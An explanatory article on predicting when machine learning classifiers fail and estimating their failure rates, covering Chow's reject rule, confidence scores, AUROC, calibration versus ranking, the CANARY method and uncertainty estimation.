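# Predicting when a machine learning system will fail, and estimating how often it fails

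## What is the difference between predicting a failure and estimating how often failures happen?

Failure prediction means judging whether a machine learning model's output for one particular input is or will be a failure. Failure-rate estimation means estimating how often the model fails across all the inputs it receives in use. A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as an X-ray or a frame from a car's camera, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a steering angle. Some outputs will be wrong, however good the fit. A radiologist needs a failure prediction to decide whether to trust the reading of one scan, while a hospital needs the failure rate to decide whether to install the software.

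Predicting failures and estimating how often they happen both require a definition of failure. For a classifier, a model that picks one label from a list, a failure is usually a wrong label. For a model that outputs a number, it is an error larger than a chosen tolerance. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, set the tolerance for a steering model at five degrees of steering-wheel angle. Their failure predictor was meant to alert the driver when the model was about to exceed it. A failure can also be a bad outcome of a whole run. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, counted any collision with a wall as a failure of a simulated car, and any fall as a failure of a simulated humanoid.

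### The conditional failure probability and the failure rate

Write x for the input. The conditional failure probability, f(x) = P(failure | x), is the chance that the model fails given that it has received x. The failure rate p is the average of f(x) over the operating distribution, meaning the inputs the system meets in use, each weighted by its frequency:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

with an integral in place of the sum where inputs vary continuously.

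In the set-up of Uesato and colleagues, x is the starting condition of a run, which the tester can choose, and Z is everything random that the tester neither sees nor controls. The chance of failure, f(x), is the probability, over draws of Z, that a run starting from x fails. A classifier usually returns the same label each time for the same image, but f(x) can still lie between 0 and 1 because the input often doesn't determine the right answer. For example, two patients may have indistinguishable scans and different diseases.

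Anyone who knew f(x) for every input, and how common each input was, could compute p. Knowing p is not enough to recover f, because very different functions can have the same average. The failure rate p also depends on where the model is used, so it can change even when f does not. The steering model that Mohseni and colleagues tested made larger errors at intersections and on sharp turns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model fails on 0.1% of frames from straight road and 5% of frames from sharp bends. If bends make up a tenth of the driving, p is 0.59%. In a mountain town where half the driving is bends, p is 2.55%.

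The overall failure rate p is also easier to check than the probability of failure on a particular input x. A tester can estimate p by counting failures in a fair sample, but a single real input yields only one outcome, which is not enough to estimate a probability. In a simulator, the tester can restart from the same x many times. Elsewhere, the best available check is to group inputs with similar predicted probabilities and count how many fail.

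### A monitor on 100,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 inputs and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Its estimated failure rate is 1%, and a sample this large makes that estimate accurate to within about 0.06 percentage points. But giving every answer the same 1% chance of being wrong would not help anyone find the 1,000 wrong ones.

Suppose the model also has a monitor, a component that watches it in use and can raise an alarm or withhold an output. This monitor gives every answer a confidence score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A failure score is the same number with the sign reversed. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every answer that scores below it. In this example, it flags 5,000 answers, including 900 of the 1,000 errors.

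| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 4,100 | 94,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Most of the field's terms can be defined from this table. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system's answer is accepted, here 95%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers, 100 in 95,000 or about 0.105%. The miss rate is the share of failures that raise no alarm, here 10%, and those 100 missed errors are called silent failures. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, 4,100 in 99,000 or about 4.1%. True alarms make up 18% of all alarms.

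That last figure compares well with flagging at random, though it looks poor on its own. Five thousand random flags would catch about 50 errors and leave the selective risk at 1%, where it started. The monitor cuts that risk by a factor of nearly ten, but it also causes 4,100 unnecessary checks. Changing the threshold to flag more cases would reduce silent failures and add more unnecessary checks. A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, but it is useless because every case still has to be checked.

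Because every threshold gives a different table, researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the area under the curve of catches against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table for a single threshold only narrows the AUROC to a range. If we pair each wrong answer with each right one, the wrong answer fell below the threshold and the right one did not in 86.3% of pairs, so the score ordered those correctly. It ordered 0.4% of pairs backwards. In the remaining pairs, both answers lie on the same side of the threshold, so we can't tell their order from the table, and the AUROC could be anything from 0.863 to 0.996.

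How useful an alarm is also depends on the failure rate. If a better classifier makes 100 errors instead of 1,000, and the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the monitor catches 90 errors among roughly 4,230 alarms, so only about 2% of alarms are true. The monitor ranks inputs as well as it did before, but the people who answer its alarms may well stop taking them seriously.

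The right response to an alarm depends on the system. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) lists handing over to a human, switching to a back-up system that might use other sensors, and sounding a warning. Each is a response to a single input. The failure rate is used to make a one-time decision about the whole system. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a car company judges that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car should then stay off the road if its rate of at-fault accidents, p, exceeds one in 100 million per mile, whatever is known about a particular mile. Establishing such a low rate with reasonable confidence by counting accidents would take at least 100 million test miles, which is why estimating very small failure rates has become a subject of its own.

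People easily confuse both tasks with uncertainty estimation and robustness evaluation. Uncertainty estimation measures how much the plausible answers to an input vary, given what the model has learned. Robustness evaluation measures how well a model's behaviour or accuracy holds up when its inputs or conditions change in a specified way.

### When is it worth withholding an answer?

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and withholding an answer has a loss of c, which could be the cost of having a person review the case. Answering on input x then has an expected loss of f(x), so the policy with the lowest expected loss withholds the answer whenever f(x) is greater than c. When f(x) equals c, either choice is optimal, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes. If a right answer instead has a loss of r and a wrong answer a loss of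 w, the threshold for f(x) becomes (c − r)/(w − r).

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters at the Burroughs Corporation in the 1950s. For a classifier that picks the most probable label, the chance of error is one minus that label's probability, so the rule withholds the answer when the top probability is 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes and c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" when the probability of positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise withholds. The decision depends only on where the probability falls relative to these thresholds, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "positive". Computing the failure rate p by averaging requires the actual chances of error, which are 12% and 4% in these two cases.

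In the example of 100,000 inputs, the monitor can reduce the operator's total cost. Suppose c = 0.02, so that one error costs as much as fifty checks. An operator who knows only that p is 1% must treat all inputs alike, and accepts every answer because that costs 1,000 units, while withholding every answer costs 2,000. With the monitor, the 100 failures that raise no alarm cost 100 units and the 5,000 checks cost another 100, for a total of 200. The advantage shrinks as c rises and disappears at c = 0.18, the share of alarms that are true. Above that, the checks cost more than the errors they prevent.

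Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but they rarely are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) gives this as its main reservation about Chow's analysis and cites work by Fumera and colleagues. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, they showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which did better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. Much of the later research on failure prediction is in effect a search for a usable substitute for f(x).

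### From character readers to neural networks

The option to withhold a decision, which engineers later called the reject option, began in character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of degraded characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer either assigns weights to the consequences of the system's decisions and minimises the expected loss, or fixes the share of characters the machine may reject and minimises the errors among the rest. Highleyman (1962) counted a misread character as an error but not a rejected one. A machine can therefore reach zero errors by rejecting every character, so an error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of characters the machine attempts.

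Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates it, the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. This is because lowering the threshold slightly below t withholds additional inputs with f(x) about equal to t, and each of them removes about t errors on average.

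The 1970 paper also links the two subjects by showing that the error rate follows from the rejection rates. If f(x) is exact, the share of inputs withheld at threshold t is the share with f(x) above t, and integrating those shares over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the average of f(x), which is p. A perfect failure predictor would therefore give the failure rate without anyone needing to know the right answer for any input. If the predictor is imperfect, errors in its score carry over into the estimate.

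*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the reasons for a model to withhold an answer into ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple. More training data may not help in these cases. Novelty covers inputs too unlike the training examples, such as those from a broken sensor. Chow's rule is still the reference point for work on the reject option. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it as a theorem for general losses. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that its rules for when a model should pass an input to an expert amount to Chow's rule under an altered probability distribution.

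The usual starting point for neural networks is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It uses the largest class probability from the softmax, the network's final step, as a confidence score and measures how well that score separates right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 0.93. The paper calls this task "error and success prediction" and also studies a second task, detecting inputs from a different distribution than the training data.

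The two tasks soon had separate literatures. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) identified four fields that all claimed to detect a classifier's failures but seldom compared their methods. Misclassification detection ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Selective classification, which developed directly from the reject option, trades coverage against selective risk. Predictive uncertainty quantification scores the model's probabilities as a whole, mixing ranking with calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, and Jaeger and colleagues found that its tests matched the stated aim least well. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears, which may still correctly label an ape of a breed missing from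 its training set. If the purpose is to catch failures, a detector that flags that picture as unfamiliar has raised a false alarm, and one that accepts a familiar bear labelled "ape" has missed a failure.

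## How much does a model's output reveal about whether it is wrong?

A classifier's output reveals a good deal about whether it is wrong, and most of that information is in the probability it gives to the predicted class. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ran it on 10,000 test images, of which it misclassified 708. The 1,000 images whose predicted class had the lowest probability included 425 of those errors, so withholding the answers for those images would have removed 60% of the errors and left 283 among the accepted answers.

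### From features to probabilities

An image classifier first turns the image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches), the last list has 768 entries. The final layer computes a number called a logit for each class by taking a weighted sum of the features and adding a constant. Each class has its own weights. If φ is the list of features, the list of logits is z = Wφ + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

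Logits can be of any size and either sign. The softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between logits affect the result. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability.

Researchers compute several confidence scores from these numbers. The table shows them for two invented three-class outputs. Output A has logits 5, 4 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. Output B has logits 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which give 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154.

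| Score | Definition | A | B | More confident output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest p | 0.727 | 0.691 | A |
| Softmax margin | largest p minus second largest | 0.460 | 0.537 | B |
| Logit margin | largest z minus second largest | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p; lower is more confident | 0.610 | 0.832 | A |
| Maximum logit | largest z | 5.0 | 2.0 | A |

The scores disagree because A has one strong rival to the predicted class and B has two weak ones. The margins compare only the top two classes, while entropy includes every class. The maximum logit also depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 3 to all of B's logits would bring its maximum up to A's without changing any of B's probabilities.

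On real data, the choice of score often matters less than this example suggests. The top probability and the entropy ranked Gogulapati's test images in almost exactly the same order, and both had an AUROC of 0.923. All five scores need only one pass through one network, unlike ensembles and dropout, which compare several predictions for the same input.

### When the top probability is the ideal score

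If the softmax probabilities equalled the true probabilities of each class given the input, the top probability would be 1 − f(x), where f(x) is the conditional failure probability. Accepting answers from highest top probability to lowest would then be Chow's rule, and no other order would give fewer expected errors at the same coverage. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives this result as the reason for treating the top probability as the natural baseline.

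Any score that puts inputs in the same order as 1 − f(x) ranks them equally well, even if it isn't an accurate probability. Even with an ideal score, some confident answers would be wrong. Among 1,000 answers that each have a true 99% chance of being right, about ten are wrong, and nothing in the input distinguishes them from the rest.

### Why training leaves confident errors

Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Doubling all three logits in output A leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.88. This cuts the loss from 0.32 to 0.13 if the predicted class is right, and raises it from 1.32 to 2.13 if the runner-up is right.

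Late in training, a network typically classifies almost all its training examples correctly, so increasing its logits lowers the average loss, and the logits grow. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) identifies this growth as a cause of overconfidence. The loss never reaches its minimum, as *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) points out, so training keeps moving probabilities towards 0 and 1 even when no training errors remain. New inputs then get large logits too, including those the network gets wrong. Gogulapati's network finished with an average training loss of 0.0068, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99.3% for the right class. On 1,000 images held back from training, its top probability averaged 98.1%, but it got only 92.4% of them right. Controlling the size of the logits may not eliminate overconfidence, because examples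 with ambiguous content or labels can still cause it, according to *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024).

An overconfident model is poorly calibrated, but its confidence can still be a good guide to which of its predictions are more likely to be wrong. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that networks that gave very high probabilities to their top class tended to be better at ranking their predictions this way. The networks that ranked poorly were underconfident. They suspect the cause is training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with a slightly lower one.

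The tester can often repair a poor ranking using only the logits. One way is to divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With a temperature of 0.5, the top probability becomes 0.88 for output A and 0.91 for output B, which reverses their order. The method that worked best in Cattelan and Silva's tests subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by their p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p), and takes the largest result as the score. The tester chooses p using a few hundred labelled images.

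The worst case in the comparison was EfficientNet-V2-XL. The network is accurate, but when its top probability was used to decide which answers to withhold, its selective risk never fell below 5%, no matter how many were withheld. After the repair, it reached a selective risk of 2% while still answering 55.3% of inputs. Fifty-eight of the 84 networks improved considerably. For the other 26, none of the methods was meaningfully better than the plain top probability.

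### What one number leaves out

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that the top probability can, by its structure, miss changes in a network's features. If the features change by a small amount δ, the top probability changes by approximately g · δ, where g is its gradient, the direction in feature space along which it rises fastest. If δ is perpendicular to g, the product is zero and the top probability hardly changes. In a space of 768 dimensions, 767 independent directions are perpendicular to g. Two images can therefore have the same 95% probability of "dog" even if only one has features typical of the dogs in the training set.

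Any smooth score that reduces 768 features to one number, even a perfect failure predictor, would give the same figure of 767 out of 768, so the figure is less serious than it sounds. The direction of g also varies from input to input, so the argument applies only to small changes around a given input. Shin and Kim accept this and conclude only that a second signal can help only if it varies in directions that leave the top probability unchanged, and that experiments must show which of those directions are related to errors.

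ViT-B/16 computes 1,000 logits from 768 features, so the logits can preserve all the information in the features. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) gives evidence that a model's features can contain information about failures that its stated confidence does not. VGGT is a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The study divides pairs of images into four groups by the model's confidence, and the failure rate falls from 64% in the least confident group to 6% in the most confident. Within each group, confidence is close to chance at distinguishing failures from successes. Some loss of accuracy is expected because confidence varies less within a group, but a small predictor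 trained on VGGT's features still does better than chance there.

### Distance from the training examples

Some methods use the features to measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the features normally vary in each direction. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to individual training examples. Trust Score compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class.

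On their own, these scores are often worse than the top probability at ranking errors. Shin and Kim compared them on altered and unusual images. For ViT-B/16, the top probability had an average AUROC of 0.854, Trust Score 0.826, a nearest-neighbour score 0.494 and the Mahalanobis score 0.423. Guessing would score 0.5. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors.

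Much of what a distance score measures is already in the softmax output, which limits what it can add when the two are combined. Shin and Kim found that comparing an input with its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, improved the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used that score alone. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the score with the top probability. Their explanation is that training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the final layer uses, so a distance along those directions mostly duplicates information in the top probability.

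Adding distance can also make error detection worse. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine the top probability and entropy with the distance to the average features of the predicted class. The AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881, and the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers rose from 8 to 34. Errors did lie farther from their class average than correct answers did, but Gogulapati hypothesizes that the top probabilities of confident answers were so close together that small, uninformative differences in distance could reorder them. The experiment used one training run on one dataset and a simple measure of distance.

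### How CANARY works

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, is designed to keep the part of the distance that the top probability lacks. It does not require retraining the classifier and has four steps.

1. Take the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. Subtract the average features from those of the new input, then remove the 512 leading directions. In ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 dimensions, called the residual.
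2. Compare this residual with the stored residuals of training images from the predicted class, and record the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. Convert the distance to a percentile, s_r, which is the share of correctly classified validation images that lie farther out. (Validation images are labelled images held back from training.) Convert the top probability in the same way to s_m, the share of those images with a lower top probability. Low values of either are grounds for suspicion.
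4. Combine the percentiles into one confidence score, S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. Choose the weight w between 0 and 1 that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images.

Shin and Kim chose nearest neighbours because the method does not assume a particular distribution for the residuals, which closely follow a bell curve in some networks but have many more extreme values in others. The percentiles put both signals on a common scale and spread out the very confident answers, which are otherwise bunched together.

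Suppose two images both have a top probability at the middle of the range (s_m = 0.5), but the first has a typical residual (s_r = 0.6) and the second an unusual one (s_r = 0.02). With w = 0.70, S is −0.64 for the first image and −1.66 for the second. The unusual residual lowers the score as much as reducing s_m from 0.5 to 0.12 would. With w = 0.95, it lowers the score only as much as reducing s_m from 0.5 to 0.42 would, so the ranking stays close to the ranking by top probability.

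### How much it improves the ranking

Shin and Kim tested each of five networks under 77 conditions of distribution shift, in which the test images differed from the training images. Seventy-five conditions came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons. Shin and Kim chose w separately for each network, using only unshifted images.

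The main measure was excess AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, minus the value that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give. CANARY matched or improved on the top probability in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition. It did so in 379 when measured by AUROC, with a largest loss of 0.02 percentage points.

| Network | AUROC of top probability, unshifted images | Weight w | AUROC of top probability, shifted images | AUROC of CANARY, shifted images | Gain in percentage points |
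|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.45 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.88 |

These gains are small. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, CANARY ranks about nine more pairs correctly for EfficientNet-B4 and fewer than one more for ViT-B/16. Excess AURC fell by 11% and 0.7% respectively. The largest average gain on any family of images was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R. CANARY also needs little time and storage, at about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 0.6 gigabytes of stored residuals for ViT-B/16.

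CANARY's gain grows as the top probability's ranking on unshifted images gets worse, which Shin and Kim call the headroom law. They checked it with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with the weaker top probability gained 0.42 points and the other 0.08. But the gain can still be small where the output is uninformative. On ImageNet-A, the top probability of ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.554, close to guessing, and CANARY raised it only to 0.556.

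*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) measures how steady the predicted label and its probability stay under six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation. On clean images, this stability score ranked errors less well than the top probability in every model family. A change can flip the label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the logits, so fragile answers can already be identified from the original output. The stability score did help when that output was misleading. It separated deliberately attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability, which tended to be higher on attacked images.

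### How far the evidence goes

The count of 382 out of 385 is weaker evidence than it looks. For each network, 75 of the 77 conditions are corrupted copies of the same photographs, so they are far from independent tests. A weight of 0.95 also keeps CANARY so close to the top probability that it can hardly do much better or worse. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, CANARY matched or improved on the top probability in 136 of 150 conditions, but a competing score based on distances to class boundaries had a higher average AUROC on both networks.

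Shin and Kim's results also cast doubt on part of their explanation. They varied the number of leading directions that CANARY removes, from none to nine-tenths of the total. For Swin-B, the AUROC of the combined score changed by less than 0.1 points between removing none and removing 512, compared with a total gain of 0.79 points. Most of that gain must therefore come from comparing the input with examples of its predicted class. The choice of comparison group mattered on ImageNet-A, where comparing with the predicted class helped every network, but comparing with the whole training set made the ranking for ViT-B/16 worse than ranking by the top probability alone.

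A more serious gap is that Shin and Kim tested CANARY against 19 other scores, but not against the temperature tuning or p-norm repair that Cattelan and Silva had used three years earlier. CANARY helps most on networks whose softmax score is weak, and a simple adjustment of the logits can often fix those scores. Some of CANARY's advantage on EfficientNet-B4 might therefore disappear after such a repair. The comparison would be fair, since both methods need a small set of labelled images for tuning.

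Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a confident error when an image's features are typical of the wrong class, because the residual is then typical too. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that when softmax confidence failed to flag unfamiliar inputs, the main reason was that their final-layer features overlapped with those of the training data. A distance computed from the same features cannot separate overlapping inputs either, so detecting these failures requires a different source of information, such as the raw image or another sensor.

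## How does uncertainty estimation differ from failure prediction?

Uncertainty estimation measures how widely the plausible answers spread, while failure prediction estimates whether the one answer the model gave is wrong. A model can therefore be uncertain without failing, or fail while it is certain. For example, Mohseni and colleagues tested a steering model that fails when its error exceeds five degrees. If the model outputs 10 degrees for a frame where any angle from 7 to 13 could be right, it is uncertain, but it won't fail because its error can't exceed three degrees. If it outputs 10 degrees for another frame with an estimated range of 9.9 to 10.1, and the right angle is 20, it fails despite being certain.

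### Noise in the data and limits of knowledge

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when two patients have indistinguishable scans but different diseases. More scans of the same sort won't remove this uncertainty, although a different test might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Many models fit the training examples about equally well, and they may disagree about a new input. More training data can reduce that disagreement.

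One network's softmax output can't show how much other equally good networks would disagree with it. A deep ensemble measures this disagreement directly. The developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), is a substitute that takes less computation to train because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran each input through the network many times, so each pass used a slightly different network.

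In both methods, the entropy of the averaged probabilities measures total uncertainty. The average of the separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two figures estimates the epistemic part. The table shows invented outputs from four networks choosing between classes A and B.

| Input | Probability of A from each network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
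|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Shared mistake (the answer is B) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Failure prediction doesn't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty. If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the ambiguous input and the unfamiliar input both have a 50% chance of failure, and Chow's rule treats them the same way. Separating them is more useful for deciding what to do next, because extra training data would help with the unfamiliar input but not the ambiguous one. However, benchmark tests have found the two estimates hard to tell apart. The shared mistake is the dangerous case, because networks that learn from the same examples can learn the same misleading pattern, and then neither entropy nor disagreement reveals the problem.

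Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to error when the inputs come from known classes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) explains this by comparing two optimal rules. To reject unfamiliar inputs, a system should compare how common an input is among familiar data with how common it is among unfamiliar data. To reject errors, it should follow Chow's rule, which rejects an input when its most likely class has a low probability. If two classes form bell curves along a line, most errors lie between the curves, where either class is plausible. Many unfamiliar inputs lie beyond the outer edges, where the most likely class has a high probability.

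Their measurements support this. For a ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-100, the top probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.849. The energy score and ODIN, both designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, did worse, at 0.768 and 0.690.

### Calibration and ranking

A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right on half its inputs and an 81% chance on the other half. If it gives every answer 90% confidence, it is calibrated, because 90% of its answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives 99% confidence on the first half and 81% on the second, it is still calibrated, and its AUROC rises to 0.75.

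Zhu and colleagues describe the difference using a standard decomposition of prediction loss into three parts. Calibration loss measures how far the stated confidence is from the accuracy of all answers given that confidence. Grouping loss measures how much the true chances of being right vary among answers with the same confidence. Noise is the remainder, which even a perfect model can't avoid. If we measure loss as the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the constant 90% has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.0081 and a noise of 0.0819. The better model removes only the grouping loss, which failure prediction depends on even though it is just 9% of the total.

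Developers often recalibrate a finished model by passing its confidence scores through a fitted function. A strictly increasing function changes the probabilities but not the order of the answers, so the AUROC and the selective risk at any given coverage stay the same. A function with flat stretches can do harm, because it gives several answers the same score and discards the order among them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) advises against histogram binning, a common recalibration method, for this reason.

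Temperature scaling is a partial exception. With two classes it can't change the order, but with three or more it can, as it did for outputs A and B in the three-class example earlier. Moving the temperature from 1 to 2 swaps every pair that ties at a temperature in between. Rabanser and Papernot therefore go too far in concluding that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small" set of inputs because two answers tie only at isolated temperatures. Still, the measured effect is often small. Even when Zhu and colleagues chose the best temperature using the test images themselves, the AUROC of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.908 to 0.909. A temperature fitted on separate validation images lowered it to 0.892.

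### Calibration methods that make ranking worse

Some calibration methods change how the network trains, so they can considerably alter the order of answers by confidence, and not always for the better. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, tested several of these methods. It measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, reduced this error from 4.1% to 3.0% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, but it also reduced the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869.

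The 2024 paper repeated the comparison with new training runs. The table gives its results for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the network already classifies confidently. The last two rows show the remedy Zhu and colleagues proposed.

| Training method | AUROC | Selective risk, averaged over all coverages | Miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate |
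|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.901 | 0.95% | 43.3% |
| Mixup | 0.862 | 1.63% | 40.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.814 | 2.59% | 46.0% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.99% | 41.4% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.942 | 0.49% | 33.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation with weight averaging | 0.941 | 0.53% | 39.4% |

The harm occurs because calibration and ranking place different requirements on confidence scores. Perfect calibration requires one in five answers with 80% confidence to be wrong, whereas a perfect ranking gives every wrong answer lower confidence than every right one. Mixup and label smoothing correct overconfidence by lowering confidence on all images, including easy ones that the network gets right, so the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap more.

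How much this matters depends on the threshold. Mixup has a worse AUROC than standard training, but it misses slightly fewer errors when the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of right answers. It must therefore do worse at some other thresholds, and an operator who withholds only the least confident answers might not notice the difference. Label smoothing is worse than standard training by all three measures.

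The remedy uses flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where the training loss is low and stays low if the weights change slightly. A right answer that stays the same under such changes probably has a wide margin over the alternatives, so Zhu and colleagues expected flat minima to separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. They combined two known techniques, sharpness-aware minimisation and stochastic weight averaging. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a short way in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several late stages of training.

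The combination improved both calibration and ranking, so good calibration doesn't require poor ranking. In the 2024 experiments, it cut the calibration error of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 3.8% to 0.5% and raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error fell from 15.0% to 2.3%, the AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.874, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.6%. But the developer has to retrain the network. The combination also missed 39% of errors on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate, more than sharpness-aware minimisation did alone.

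### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot ask what else separates a real selective classifier from a perfect one, which they define as an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is a, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. The gap at coverage c is the oracle's accuracy minus the real classifier's. In the example of 100,000 inputs, the oracle would make no errors at the monitor's coverage, so the gap equals the selective risk, 0.105 percentage points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC.

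They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

1. Noise: some inputs don't determine the right answer, so even the best possible classifier makes errors among the accepted answers.
2. Approximation error: the model is too limited to match the best possible classifier.
3. Ranking error: the score selects the wrong inputs to accept. This term is the average chance of being right in the best possible selection of the same size, minus the average in the actual selection.
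4. Statistical error: the tester measures the gap on a finite sample of n inputs. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
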